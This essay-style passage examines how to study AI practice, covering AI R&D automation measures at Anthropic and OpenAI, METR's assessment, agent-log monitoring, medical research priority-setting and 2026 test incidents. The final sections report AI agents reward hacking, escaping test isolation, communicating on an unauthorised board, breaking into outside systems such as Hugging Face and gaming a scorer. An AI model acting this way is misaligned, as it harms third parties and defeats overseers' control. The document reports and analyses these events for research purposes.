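OpenAI also looked at how often researchers sought help from colleagues, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on an AI's judgement. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main technical-support channel. Fewer people attended sessions where staff helped colleagues with their experiments, and one team stopped holding these sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions, so agents are a likely explanation, although requests could also have fallen for other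 reasons.

Later in September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas it measured had reached AL5.

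*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then analysed how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

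The ratings could be too high if Claude overstates its part in the work, or too low if the records omit some of what it did. People could check a random sample of the ratings. Even a correct rating would partly measure how much staff trust the model, because a manager who stops giving detailed instructions can move a task from AL3 to AL4 without any change in the model. The rise from under 1% to 26% is still large enough to suggest a real change in how Anthropic works, but it doesn't show that research became 26% faster. Any change in speed depends on how long the tasks used to take and what now holds the research up.

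Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what this means for research, assuming that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. All of the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption is a large one, since AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job.

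### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For a time, the public had to rely on the companies' own accounts of these measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so people need direct evidence from inside the companies.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI.

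METR also collected Anthropic employees' own estimates through interviews and informal Slack polls. On average, those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's first developer trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates. They also describe individuals using the newest model, whereas the 1.9 figure describes the company's progress over a year, for most of which that model did not exist.

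The formula at the start of this section shows how both figures could be right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 52% of the work that determines progress, and didn't change their speed at the other 48%, overall progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. Nobody has shown that the work divides this way, but the example shows why employees' reports can't be converted directly into a rate of progress.

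Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say when they depended on the removed evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR's assessment is much better than the company's word alone, but outsiders still have to take much of it on trust.

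Measurements of how people and AI systems work can also bear directly on whether a company's safety policy requires action. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research, and METR separately reviewed the company's position on it in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the company's policy and METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold called "dramatic acceleration".

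### When AI agents do the work

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Someone who directs several agents is still a practitioner, but may know little about what each one did. If an agent tries five approaches and deletes four, its supervisor may see only the fifth. Even an honest supervisor with a perfect memory would then give an incomplete answer when asked how the team debugs its code.

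The agents' logs can record discarded attempts, failed commands and the moments when a person intervened. They can also record several agents at once, whereas people struggle to divide their time between overlapping tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts as an alternative way to study the acceleration of AI research.

There are so many logs that AI has to read most of them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Researchers who use similar systems to study practice would also need people to check a random sample, because they couldn't tell from the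 most urgent cases how often the AI misreads ordinary work.

These logs, like other records of use, don't record people's reasons, so interviews are still necessary. Owen's interviewees also said that some researchers need to write the code themselves to understand their results. Logs might show that an agent saved such a researcher a week, but only later conversations with her would show whether she had lost the understanding she needed for the next experiment.

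Outsiders rarely have access to logs from inside AI companies. Anthropic has let outside groups analyse about 250,000 conversations from its Claude.ai and Claude Code products. The groups used their own research questions and were free to publish inconvenient results. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, potential misuse, confidential information and accuracy. A similar arrangement for internal research records would let others check the companies' automation figures, though the confidential material would be far more sensitive, judging by the redactions in METR's report.

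Benchmark builders are also starting to use records of real work. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents' research ability in real researchers' sessions and workspaces. In 2024, Owen saw others guessing which tasks were relevant. Using real work reduces the need to guess, but it limits the benchmark to work that researchers have recorded and agreed to share.

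## How survey findings can be turned into research priorities

Researchers can use interviews, questionnaires and logs to learn where practitioners get stuck, but they still have to decide which of those difficulties to work on, if any. In a hypothetical survey of 100 teams, 60 report trouble keeping track of their training data, and five report that their model sometimes shows one customer's records to another. The data problem is far more common, but it may take up only an hour or two of each team's week, and several companies may already sell software for it. The leaks could do serious harm, and perhaps nobody is working on a fix.

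To rank the two problems, the group needs to know how much harm each does, how tractable it is and how neglected it is. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied experts' ratings of importance and tractability, which leaves out neglectedness. The group also needs to hear from people outside the survey, because an engineer can report that records leaked but the customers know better how the leak harmed them.

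### The James Lind Alliance's procedure

Medicine has a well-developed procedure for part of this problem. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative set up in 2004, helps patients, carers (people, often relatives, who look after a patient) and clinicians choose medical research questions together. It does this through priority-setting partnerships, each covering one condition or area of care. According to the Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*, a partnership lasts 12 to 18 months and has to find its own funding. A neutral adviser chairs the steering group that oversees it, which typically has about 12 people.

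*Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent partnership from start to finish. Palliative care supports people with life-limiting illnesses, for example by relieving their symptoms.

1. The partnership asked one open question, about what future research should address to improve the experience of seriously ill people and those close to them. It received 1,032 usable replies.
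2. The replies contained 2,052 separate points. The partnership dropped 418 of these, and an information specialist grouped the rest into summary questions. A group that included people with personal experience of serious illness spent 12 hours refining them, which left 79 questions.
3. The team checked the 79 questions against systematic reviews, which collect and assess the existing studies on a subject. It found 292 relevant reviews, but none fully answered a question, so all 79 stayed on the list.
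4. In a second survey, 626 people rated the questions on a four-point scale from very low to very high priority. The team took the top 20 among people with personal experience and the top 20 among professionals. The two sets overlapped heavily, leaving 24 questions.
5. Twenty people met in London to discuss and rank the 24 questions, with three independent facilitators. Five were carers, four were bereaved relatives or friends, and 11 were health and social care professionals.

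Care for people with dementia came first.

Two of the Alliance's rules limit the influence of people with a stake in the answer. Researchers can help with the process but can't vote unless they are also clinicians, and organisations with significant commercial interests, such as drug companies, can't take part.

The workshop changed the order a great deal. Pain relief had ranked first in the second survey but fell to 22nd. Care for people with several illnesses rose to fifth, though professionals had ranked it 20th and people with personal experience 33rd.

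Discussion may have improved the ranking, because participants could hear each other's reasons. The change may also reflect who attended the workshop. Sixty-one people living with a life-limiting illness had answered the second survey, but none attended. A separate advisory group of people with personal experience wanted the partnership to promote all 24 questions instead of the usual ten, partly so that pain relief would not be overlooked.

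Rules about scope can also exclude questions that people care about. In 2010 a partnership on type 1 diabetes received 1,143 suggested questions and rejected 249 at the start, mostly because they were not about treatment. Snow, Crocker and Crowe (2015), in *Missed opportunities for impact in patient and carer involvement*, found that 35.6% of patients and carers had at least one question rejected, compared with 16.5% of other respondents.

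Many of these questions asked about a cure. No patient sat on the steering group when it was deciding which questions to reject. Participants at the final workshop noticed that the subject was missing and asked for it back, and the partnership added a narrower question about stem cell therapy.

The procedure supplies only some of the information that a list of difficulties lacks. The evidence check helps show which questions are neglected, patients and carers have a say, and the procedure uses votes in place of an estimate of harm. But no step requires anyone to estimate tractability, so a question can reach the top ten even if nobody has a good idea of how to answer it.

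### Patients' priorities and the research actually done

Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with medical research from roughly the same period. They classified the 126 treatments mentioned in the priorities, then those in random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials that had recruited patients in the UK. The percentages in the table come from an erratum they published later that year.

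| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and similar products | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything else, including exercise, psychological therapy, education and care services | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Drugs made up twice as large a share of the non-commercial trials as of the priorities. This is more interesting than the commercial figures, which are no surprise because drug companies test what they hope to sell.

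The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Crowe and colleagues put a priority in the last row if it named no particular treatment. One such priority asked which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, which a drug trial might well answer. The team also used a register made up mostly of clinical trials, which can miss other kinds of research on non-drug care. Because the trials ran while the partnerships were still at work, the comparison can't show that anyone ignored the results.

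Crowe and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose drug trials partly because they are usually easier to design and interpret than trials of psychological therapies or care services. If so, tractability influenced researchers' choices, but the partnerships had not estimated it. A mismatch between users' priorities and researchers' choices is therefore not always a mistake by the researchers.

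A comparison for a single disease found much more agreement. Boddy, Cowan and colleagues (2017), in *Does funded research reflect the priorities of people living with type 1 diabetes?*, compared 859 questions from patients and carers with 172 British research projects. Both the questions and the projects addressed controlling blood sugar and preventing complications, and patients' questions about causes and cures matched laboratory research on cells. The team used people's original questions, including those the diabetes partnership had rejected. Some of the agreement would have disappeared if the team had used only the partnership's final list.

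Some gaps still remained. For example, patients wanted an alternative to painful injections, but none of the projects dealt with this. Patients and researchers could also mean different things by the same subject. On the delivery of care, patients asked why they couldn't get enough blood test strips, whereas researchers studied why so few patients came for eye screening. AI practitioners and researchers could easily agree in a survey that "testing" is important and have similarly different questions in mind.

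### What funders did with the lists

Some funders act on the results. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a UK public funder that also pays for the Alliance's coordination, invites proposals for research on the priorities that partnerships set. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* lists four priorities from the palliative care partnership: dying well at home, the skills carers need, care for people with several illnesses, and care for people who live alone or are isolated. An earlier call covered dementia.

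All five subjects came from the workshop's top ten. They include care for people with several illnesses but not pain relief, so the choices of 20 people at the workshop may already be affecting which research the NIHR funds.

In one of the best examples of the procedure, a partnership of patients and clinicians made breathing exercises for asthma a priority, and a funder then paid for a randomised trial. The chair of a British respiratory research group told Crowe and colleagues that without the partnership, nobody would have found out how much support the subject had.

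The record is weaker in childhood cancer. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance…*, matched 452 studies, worth nearly £113 million, with a partnership's 23 priorities. Studies that dealt at least partly with the top priority, finding more effective and kinder treatments, received £94.2 million. Five priorities received no funding, including the children's own first choice, which was to make hospital a better experience through changes such as better food, toys and open visiting.

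Funders awarded some of that money before they could have seen the list, because the study counted grants from January 2020 and the partnership only began collecting questions that year. All 452 studies matched at least one priority, but a priority as broad as "effective and kinder treatments" would cover a large part of cancer research whether or not anyone had consulted patients. The zero for hospital experience is also hard to interpret, since a hospital can improve its food without a study.

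Before the count, representatives of 16 funders met to discuss the priorities. What they thought they were funding largely matched what they thought they should fund. This is a good reason to check grant records as well as ask funders whether they follow a list.

Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships for *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020). Funders described the partnerships' priority lists as one influence among many. Researchers tended to cite a list to strengthen the case for a study they already planned, and the team heard of nobody who had changed plans or dropped a project because of one. The team could have missed such cases with only 20 interviews, but they are probably not common.

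The lists also need more work before researchers can use them. Priorities are usually broad subjects, so somebody has to find out which parts remain unanswered, write a precise question and design a study. In one case, a funder issued a funding call without consulting anyone from the partnership, and worded it so badly that nobody could write a suitable proposal.

People may act more readily on a list they have written themselves. In 2015 a research network for children's emergency medicine in the UK and Ireland chose its priorities from 60 questions supplied by its own members, without involving patients or families. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026) reports that the network has since dealt with most of those priorities. The network ran its own studies, so it had fewer people to persuade. Its members may also have chosen questions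 they already wanted to study.

### What AI research could borrow

AI researchers could copy several parts of the procedure with little effort. They could begin with an open-ended question, publish a record of how they turned replies into priorities, and rank each group's answers separately before combining them. They could also check whether somebody has already solved a problem before asking people to vote on it.

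That check would be less reliable in AI than in medicine because companies leave much of their work unpublished. AI researchers would need to ask practitioners which solutions they have tried, and ask companies what they are working on.

The Alliance's voting rules are harder to copy. Excluding researchers and companies with a commercial interest would remove most of the people who train the largest models, but including them would give votes to people whose employers might gain from particular answers. A reasonable compromise would be to let them vote but publish their ranking separately.

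Practitioners are also more like doctors than patients. When an engineer runs a hiring model, the job applicants are closer to being the patients. A survey of only engineers therefore resembles a partnership made up only of clinicians. In the palliative care partnership, people with personal experience ranked managing restlessness and sudden confusion eighth, while professionals ranked it 24th. Engineers and the people their systems affect might differ at least as much.

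The procedure is also slow. The palliative care partnership took 21 months, from May 2023 to February 2025, and in that time AI practitioners may replace the tools they complained about. A shorter procedure, repeated more often, would suit them better even if each round were less thorough.

To turn survey findings into a ranking, an AI group could first rewrite each difficulty as a question that research could answer, because "testing is hard" does not describe a project. It would then remove questions that others have answered or are likely to answer soon. For the rest, it would ask affected people and security or safety specialists about the possible harm, and ask researchers how much progress a fixed budget would bring. Finally, it would compare the best candidate with the weakest project on its existing agenda, since the new project would have to replace that one.

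### When a survey is worth its cost

A group can estimate beforehand whether a survey would be worth doing. In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

A safety group can afford one project. Project A is a warning system that connects to companies' existing monitoring of their models. It is worth 10, on some scale of harm prevented, if most companies have such monitoring, and 2 if they don't. Project B is a test that the group can run without the companies' help, and it is worth 5 either way. If the group thinks it equally likely that most companies do or don't monitor their models, the expected value of A is:

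0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

This is more than 5, so without a survey the group should choose A.

Now suppose the group can run a survey that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. At even odds, the survey is equally likely to give either answer. If it indicates that most companies monitor their models, the probability that they really do rises to 80%, and A is worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

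If the survey indicates the opposite, the probability falls to 20%, and A is worth:

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

The group would then switch to B and get 5 instead. Averaging over the two possible answers gives:

0.5 × 8.4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.7

The survey raises the expected result from 6 to 6.7, a gain of 0.7 before subtracting the staff time, money and delay it requires. If these outweigh the gain, the group should start on A without a survey. Even a perfect survey would raise the expected result only to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, a gain of 1.5.

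The result changes if the group is already 90% sure that most companies monitor their models. A is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 without a survey. The chance that the same survey would indicate a lack of monitoring is:

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

Of that 0.26, 0.18 comes from cases where the survey is wrong, so even after the discouraging answer, the probability that most companies do monitor their models would be 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. A would then be worth about 7.5, still more than B. The encouraging answer would raise A's value further. Since the group would choose A after either answer, the survey is worth nothing for this choice.

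The group can also calculate how doubtful it would have to be to switch from A to B. If *p* is the probability that most companies monitor their models, A is worth 2 + 8*p*, which is less than B's value of 5 when *p* is below 37.5%. A survey with 80% accuracy can change the choice only if the group's starting estimate is between about 13% and 71%. Below that range the group would choose B whatever the survey found, and above it the group would always choose A. If the group is 90% sure that most companies monitor their models, a survey would need about 94% accuracy before a contrary finding could change the choice, and a survey of volunteers who skip questions is unlikely to be that accurate.

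In practice, few groups can put exact values on their projects, and the 80% is a guess too. But they can usually do something simpler, which is to name the decision a survey could change, and the answer that would change it, before starting the survey. The group in the example could write down that it will switch to B if the survey indicates that most companies don't monitor their models. A security team could do the same for the access it assumes in its planned attack. If nobody can name such an answer, the group should probably spend the money on the research itself.

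Deciding beforehand which result would change the group's choice also improves the survey, and makes it harder for the group to explain away an answer it dislikes. The group can put the question about monitoring near the start, before people lose interest, and work out how many replies it needs. If it will switch projects below 50%, a result of 68% with a margin of 12 points favours A fairly clearly, while 55% with the same margin does not.

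Staley's interviews suggest that medical partnerships would have benefited from this rule. One charity's partnership leader said "there's no point in identifying your Top 10, if you don’t have a plan". Charities that both led a partnership and funded research already had decisions to make with the results, and some used the priorities to write funding calls and judge proposals. Other partnerships finished their list and then had to look for a funder who wanted it.

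The rule is harder to apply to an open-ended survey, which is useful partly because it turns up ideas nobody thought to list. Before the asthma partnership, a funder could hardly have named breathing exercises as the answer that would change its plans. But it could still have named the decision, for example by reserving money for one of the partnership's top ten questions and agreeing how to choose among them.

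## Whether present practice is a good guide to future risk

An accurate survey of present practice can still mislead a group whose research will take five years and concerns systems nobody has built. Defenders of agendas based on argument therefore doubt that practice is the right place to start.

### Objections to starting from practice

Practitioners can report only the failures of systems they have used. MIRI worried about a system too capable for anyone to correct. No engineer has worked with such a system, so surveying more engineers would not help.

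The best reply is that the harm would also depend on the organisation running the system, and such organisations already exist. Their staff can say today who monitors an agent, who may stop it, and how they check that a test environment is sealed off. Researchers can therefore use a survey to check some of the conditions in a threat model years before anyone could observe the failure. A survey is much less likely to reveal a new kind of failure, so somebody still has to supply the threat model.

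Defenders also point out that a problem nobody works on may be the one that most needs work. Engineers tend to mention difficulties they have spent time on, so a list of their complaints will partly repeat what companies already pay people to fix. Such a list could strengthen the preference for easy problems that worries Wentworth.

But a survey can find neglected problems if it asks about them. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed the tests of its models' abilities, especially those that outside partners ran. An interviewer might well have found the gap by listing every place where the company's agents ran and asking who was watching each one. Finding a gap doesn't show that it matters, however, since people also neglect problems that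 are trivial or hopeless.

The hardest objection to answer is that practitioners may not know about a threat, which makes their lack of concern weak evidence that the risk is low. How weak depends on whether they would notice the threat. In an invented example, a safety group thinks there is a 30% chance that a threat is serious. If it is harmless, there is a 95% chance that a survey will find little concern. If it is serious but hard to notice, the chance is still 80%. After a survey finds little concern, the probability that the threat is serious becomes:

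0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

The survey has barely changed the group's estimate. If the threat were easy to notice, so that a survey had only a 20% chance of finding little concern about a serious threat, the same result would lower the estimate to about 8%.

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had detected the break-ins. Both would presumably have said in a survey that no AI agent had ever attacked them.

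Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking about exposure instead of worry, as Grosse and colleagues did when they asked who could send inputs to a model. An engineer who has never heard of a threat can still say whether anyone reads the logs. But people can also be wrong about their exposure, and then researchers need records or a direct inspection.

### Pragmatic AI Safety

Some safety researchers think their field should learn from machine learning, though not necessarily through surveys. In Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 series of forum posts, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that safety researchers should understand how machine learning makes progress and copy much of that process. They wanted this approach to complement others.

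According to Hendrycks and Woodside, machine-learning researchers take a large goal, find a smaller problem that resembles it, and agree on a way to score solutions. Many groups then try many things and keep what works. Theory offers little guidance, and often nobody can explain a successful technique even afterwards. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that mathematical theory had largely failed to improve modern systems and that safety researchers should expect the same.

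To support their picture of the field, they cited data from 12 conferences, where the top 1% of papers from 2016 received 52.7% of the citations and the bottom half received 2.8%. They also cited a 2014 experiment in which two committees reviewed the same conference papers. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with an expected 77.5% if both had chosen at random. Both findings concern how researchers publish and offer little evidence about the people who maintain deployed systems, so they provide only part of what critics of research agendas want.

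A commenter, Morgan Rogers, agreed that safety researchers need to understand a community they hope to influence, but asked how facts such as the turnover of doctoral students would help them do it. Rogers also complained that the post suggested no actions.

In a reply that Hendrycks hadn't reviewed, Woodside said that far more people had worked on making AI systems capable than on making them safe. He argued that the experience of those who worked on capabilities was therefore the best available evidence about which kinds of research can shape these systems. He accepted that this evidence wouldn't matter to anyone who thought gradual engineering could never make AI safe. He said such a person should work on theory but expect it to fail.

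Rogers was not persuaded. Theory had guided machine learning for decades, and learning from data replaced it because it produced more capable systems, but that doesn't show that those systems were safer. People had also used theory to predict some failures before anyone saw them in real systems. In addition, many researchers were already doing gradual engineering.

The disagreement is about whether making a system safe is like making it capable. A researcher who raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 91% can see the improvement the same day. But a safety method may have to prevent a failure that appears in no test, and a community that is good at raising scores could miss it. Woodside's argument is therefore strongest for safety problems that researchers can measure well.

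The posts contained a better answer to Rogers than the one Woodside gave. Hendrycks and Woodside observed that new techniques regularly make whole families of older methods obsolete, while datasets, research communities and safety habits tend to last. This fact about the field could change what a funder pays for. Somebody who cared about AI safety in 2009 could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful in 2022, but could have trained researchers who later became professors.

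Hendrycks and Woodside did not always trust surveys. They had claimed that "safety" and "value alignment" were unpopular terms among machine-learning researchers, and a reader pointed out that AI Impacts' 2016 survey seemed to conflict with this. Woodside answered that the claim came mainly from Hendrycks's years in the field, and that surveys don't always capture how people feel about a research area. But he also cited the same survey, in which over 60% of respondents had treated one version of the alignment problem as a low priority for the present.

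### Ngo's argument about concepts

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, comes close to the opposite conclusion. He argues that the basic concepts alignment researchers think with, which he calls their ontology, turned out to describe language models better than machine learning's own.

One of Ngo's examples is giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language. Machine-learning researchers used to think of an agent's goal as something its designers specify through a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, so an instruction had no obvious place in the theory. Another example is situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as knowing that somebody is testing it. He thinks the field has since adopted both ideas without working out how they fit with the rest of its thinking.

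Ngo now considers it a significant mistake that Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, pushed alignment researchers to engage with machine-learning concepts. Explaining an idea in machine-learning terms took a lot of work, drew objections that seemed like nitpicking, and sometimes muddled the idea. For example, the term "goal misgeneralization" implies that an agent has failed to learn the correct lesson from its training, but Ngo thinks the real problem is that nobody has defined the correct lesson. He thinks new alignment ideas needed protection from machine-learning researchers until the ideas were more developed. However, he credits those researchers with pushing people to be more precise and to know the existing literature.

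Surveys have this problem too, because a questionnaire written in a field's usual terms can't easily cover something the field has no term for. Interviews are less vulnerable, because an engineer can describe a model that behaved differently when tested without having heard the term "situational awareness".

Commenters on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* disputed several of its examples. One agreed with Ngo about weak-to-strong generalization, an OpenAI project in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones. As this commenter remembered it, the team had deliberately framed the project so that machine-learning researchers could contribute, and it had not worked out. Ngo praises outsiders for understanding models in terms of personas, the characters a model can take on, but leogao called that work unfalsifiable. He argued that ordinary safety work at AI companies does more good,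 because if powerful AI is close, the alignment of current models matters directly. Another commenter thought the persona idea had helped guide useful experiments. Someone else objected to Ngo's account of how researchers think about scheming, and didn't want experiments to wait until everyone agreed on what "alignment" means.

Ngo chose his examples in 2026, when he could already see which ideas had succeeded. If alignment researchers had introduced 20 concepts and only five had proved useful, he could still have found two good ones to write about. A fair test would start with concepts from alignment writing published before, say, 2019. People who didn't know the outcome would write down what each concept predicted, and others would compare the predictions with how language models behave. The test would also have to cover machine learning's concepts in the same way.

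Some candidates would be hard to score. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a forum post, describes an argument that powerful AI systems will have "fundamentally alien" internal concepts, so nobody will be able to translate human ideas into them reliably. Today's language models discuss human ideas fluently, but that doesn't show the prediction has failed, because the argument concerns much more powerful systems and fluent language doesn't prove that a model's internal concepts resemble ours.

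Ngo's way of assigning credit also makes it hard for an example to count against alignment researchers. He credits them when one of their concepts works, but when one goes wrong, as he thinks "goal misgeneralization" did, he tends to blame the attempt to please machine-learning researchers. He acknowledges that personas, which may be a useful concept, were not among either community's original concepts. He also thinks that much of today's alignment vocabulary, including "scheming" and "misuse", is too vague for clear thinking. His examples are therefore decent evidence that a field's own concepts can lead its researchers to miss things, but weak evidence that alignment researchers predict better in general.

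### How quickly findings go out of date

Even a survey with the right concepts may describe systems that people have stopped using. Pan and colleagues finished the fieldwork for their study of production agents in November 2025 and presented it at a conference in July 2026. If the length of task that AI systems can manage doubles about every four months, then over those eight months it grows by a factor of:

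2^(8/4) = 4

If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, a limit of two hours when the fieldwork ended in November would rise to eight hours by the conference in July. Over the 15 months between the earliest interviews, in April 2025, and the conference, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(15/4), or about 13. These results depend heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months, task length would grow only about 2.2 times between November and July.

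The models have changed. Ten of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the best available at the time. By July 2026, Anthropic was investigating incidents involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

Practice may lag well behind ability, so a fourfold increase in what models can do need not lead teams to let their agents run four times as long. Most of the agents in the study stopped for a person within ten steps, partly because developers had limited them on purpose. New models can also break an agent that a team built around an old one, so some teams keep the old model running. But Claude Code's longest working sessions nearly doubled in three months, which suggests that practice can still change quickly. The finding about ten steps is therefore probably among the first to go out of date.

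Pan and colleagues expect details to change but the underlying principles to remain useful. This is plausible, but one of their principles is that teams give up some capability to keep their agents reliable, and teams will have less reason to do so if models become reliable enough. Researchers could prepare for this by asking developers what would have to change before they let an agent run for longer. The answer would probably stay useful for longer than knowing the current limit on run time, and it might help researchers tell when that limit is about to change.

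Findings about data access tend to last longer because that access often depends on laws and contracts. For example, a better language model wouldn't lift the restrictions on pupils' data that Holstein's interviewees described in 2019. Some teams in the production-agent study used open models because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data. Access to the model is less stable because it can change with each new product.

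Incentives also change slowly. Critics of benchmarks still make much the same complaint that Jaime Carbonell made in 1992. A survey finding that managers give safety checks too little time would probably still be useful a few years later, unless a new law or a serious accident had changed things since.

A safety group could therefore ask a few questions about autonomy every few months and leave the questions about data and incentives for a longer survey every two or three years. Even an old figure on autonomy can be useful if the trend is clear. If a project is worth doing once half of deployed agents run for more than ten steps, and a survey a year ago found that 45% did and the share was rising, the group can reasonably start.

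### The 2026 incidents as a test of foresight

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations' computers during hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Meta has reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These incidents are a rare chance to check which causes people had predicted by reasoning and which were ordinary errors that a study of practice might have caught.

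OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, shared information on an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass a test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) names reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend) as a primary cause. It compares the incident to a game-playing agent from a decade earlier that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race.

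People had therefore known about this general behaviour for years, partly because they had watched a simple system do it. This counts against the objection that people can't learn about the risks of future systems from present ones. It also qualifies the advice in Pragmatic AI Safety, where Hendrycks and Woodside expected a new wave of techniques to make much safety research on reinforcement learning obsolete. Whether or not the methods became obsolete, the problem seen in a boat-racing game also occurred in language models.

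Some people had foreseen the danger much more specifically. On 1 July, ten days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, warned a conference audience that models might be "overzealous" in trying to help and attack the computers they run on. The Stack, a technology site that reported his talk, also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning after earlier tests showed models escaping their environments.

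By the time of Bhardwaj's talk, agents in OpenAI's training runs had reached the internet without permission. One team had noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how the agents were communicating. Interviews with several teams might have brought these observations together. But this example, like Ngo's, is hard to judge, because staff at a large company give many warnings and nobody has published a count of those that came to nothing.

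Other causes could have been found without a theory of AI. OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A researcher could have found this gap by asking which tests ran without monitoring.

The test also contained 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that OpenAI models had tried but never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may have been difficult but possible. Still, checking whether a task has a solution is routine, and OpenAI had audited programming benchmarks for similar faults only months before.

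A survey of engineers could not have revealed the software flaws that the agents exploited, because nobody knew about them. Interviews would also have missed much of what the agents were trying to do. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt writes in the report that the agents worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. People learned this by investigating the agents' records afterward.

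Anthropic's case depended much more on an ordinary mistake. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew this, so a questionnaire would have produced a sincere but wrong answer, while testing the connection could have revealed the error.

Reading a sample of past tests would probably have failed too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem behaviour in six, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, whereas checking the connection doesn't depend on catching a rare event.

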